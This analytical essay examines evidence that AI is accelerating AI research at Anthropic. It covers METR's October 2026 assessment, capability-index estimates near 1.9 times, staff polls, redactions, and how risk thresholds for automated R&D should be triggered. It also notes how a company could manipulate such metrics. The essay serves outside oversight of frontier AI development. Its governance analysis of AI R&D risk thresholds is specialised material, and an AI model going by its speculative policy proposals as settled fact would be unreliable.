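Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if a line of code is as useful as it used to be, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. In a simple formula that gives code and all other inputs equal weight, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If code has a quarter of the weight, the figure is 1.7. Kwa notes that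 others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from faster progress to the speed of researchers. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress, doubling progress while training compute grows at its usual rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

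Algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find. If labour had a weight of one-third instead of one-half, the first range would be 8 to 27 times, so the estimate of ten depends heavily on a weight that nobody has measured well.

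### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much better data than outsiders usually get. From 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, compute and staffing. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

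*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

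The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and most fitted the data about equally well.

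When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 per cent faster than the baseline suggests, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

### Judgement as a way to combine indicators

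The indicators METR had for Anthropic differ by almost a factor of nine.

| Indicator | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates of how much faster they work, October 2026 | about 12 times |
| Merged code per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times |
| Rise in the capability index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times as fast |
| Rise in the capability index, all developers' models | 1.4 times as fast |

A formula like the one regulators use for banks would give each indicator a fixed weight. Equal weights give a result of 5.8 here, which has no clear meaning because the figures measure different things over different periods. Experts can instead judge how well each figure fits a given explanation. For example, the staff estimate that they work 12 times faster is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run. The estimate is also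 very rough because staff gave it by emoji in informal Slack polls.

An invented example shows how such a judgement works. Suppose evaluators think staff would report such large gains with a probability of 60 per cent if progress had doubled and 40 per cent if it had not. The poll result then raises the odds of a doubling by a factor of 1.5. If the evaluators put the corresponding probabilities for the index results at 60 and 10 per cent, those results raise the odds by a factor of 6. Together, the two indicators would turn even odds into odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the factors is correct only if the indicators' errors are independent, and evaluators may disagree about any of these probabilities.

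METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report showed how much this kind of weighing can matter. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". A fixed formula would still have included the survey. METR instead agreed that the risk from automated research was very low because its own tests and the lack of public reports of automation supported that conclusion.

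The drawback of expert judgement is that nobody can rerun it, though we can partly check it against what the experts expected beforehand. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they just found what they expected, but it also means their earlier judgement was probably wrong.

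### What outsiders can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of why one laboratory is accelerating could speed up its rivals. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the full evidence. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

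Outsiders can reanalyse the points on METR's published graph. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted them and found that another account also fits them well: scores jumped when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that with the public models alone, one could argue for the jump without any lasting acceleration. The scores of unreleased models, which only Anthropic could have supplied, make that argument much harder to defend.

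Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders cannot check either. They also cannot check whether METR's result applies to less clearly defined work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without making the evidence public. If two teams working separately both arrived at about 2, readers could be more confident that the figure did not depend on one team's views. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors, which would allow this comparison. Chan and colleagues suggest another approach, sharing the most sensitive metrics only with auditors or governments.

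### A single trigger or several indicators

The main statistical argument for using several indicators is that their errors partly cancel. If three indicators of the same quantity each have a typical error of 0.6, and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.35. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error is 0.49, so three related benchmarks help less than three different kinds of evidence.

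Several indicators are also harder to manipulate than a single one. A company that wanted to report less AI-led research could have a person sign off each project and call it human-led. To hide the change completely, it would also have to alter how its staff spend their time and where its compute goes, which would slow its research. But a company with 14 metrics can usually find a reassuring one to publicise.

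A single indicator makes it clearer when a company has to act. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The same threshold could also apply to every company. IFP, a think tank, proposes thresholds for automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources towards spreading the benefits of AI or making further automation safer.

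Anthropic's experience shows that deciding whether even a single threshold has been crossed can require a lot of judgement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

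Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has passed the threshold. Anthropic's stock-market filing said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled. A rule that requires action once the company can no longer rule out a doubling would already apply, but one that requires confidence that progress has doubled would not. It also matters how much of the acceleration AI caused, because if AI caused 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, its contribution alone would raise the pace only to about 1.7.

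One indicator would probably work better for deciding when an inside assessment must start, and several for deciding what the company should do next. The trigger should be something the company can count under a written rule, such as the share of compute that its research agents use, and the threshold should be low, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary assessment. The assessment would also need a deadline. METR's took eleven weeks, and in that time a company progressing at twice its former pace would do what used to take about five months.
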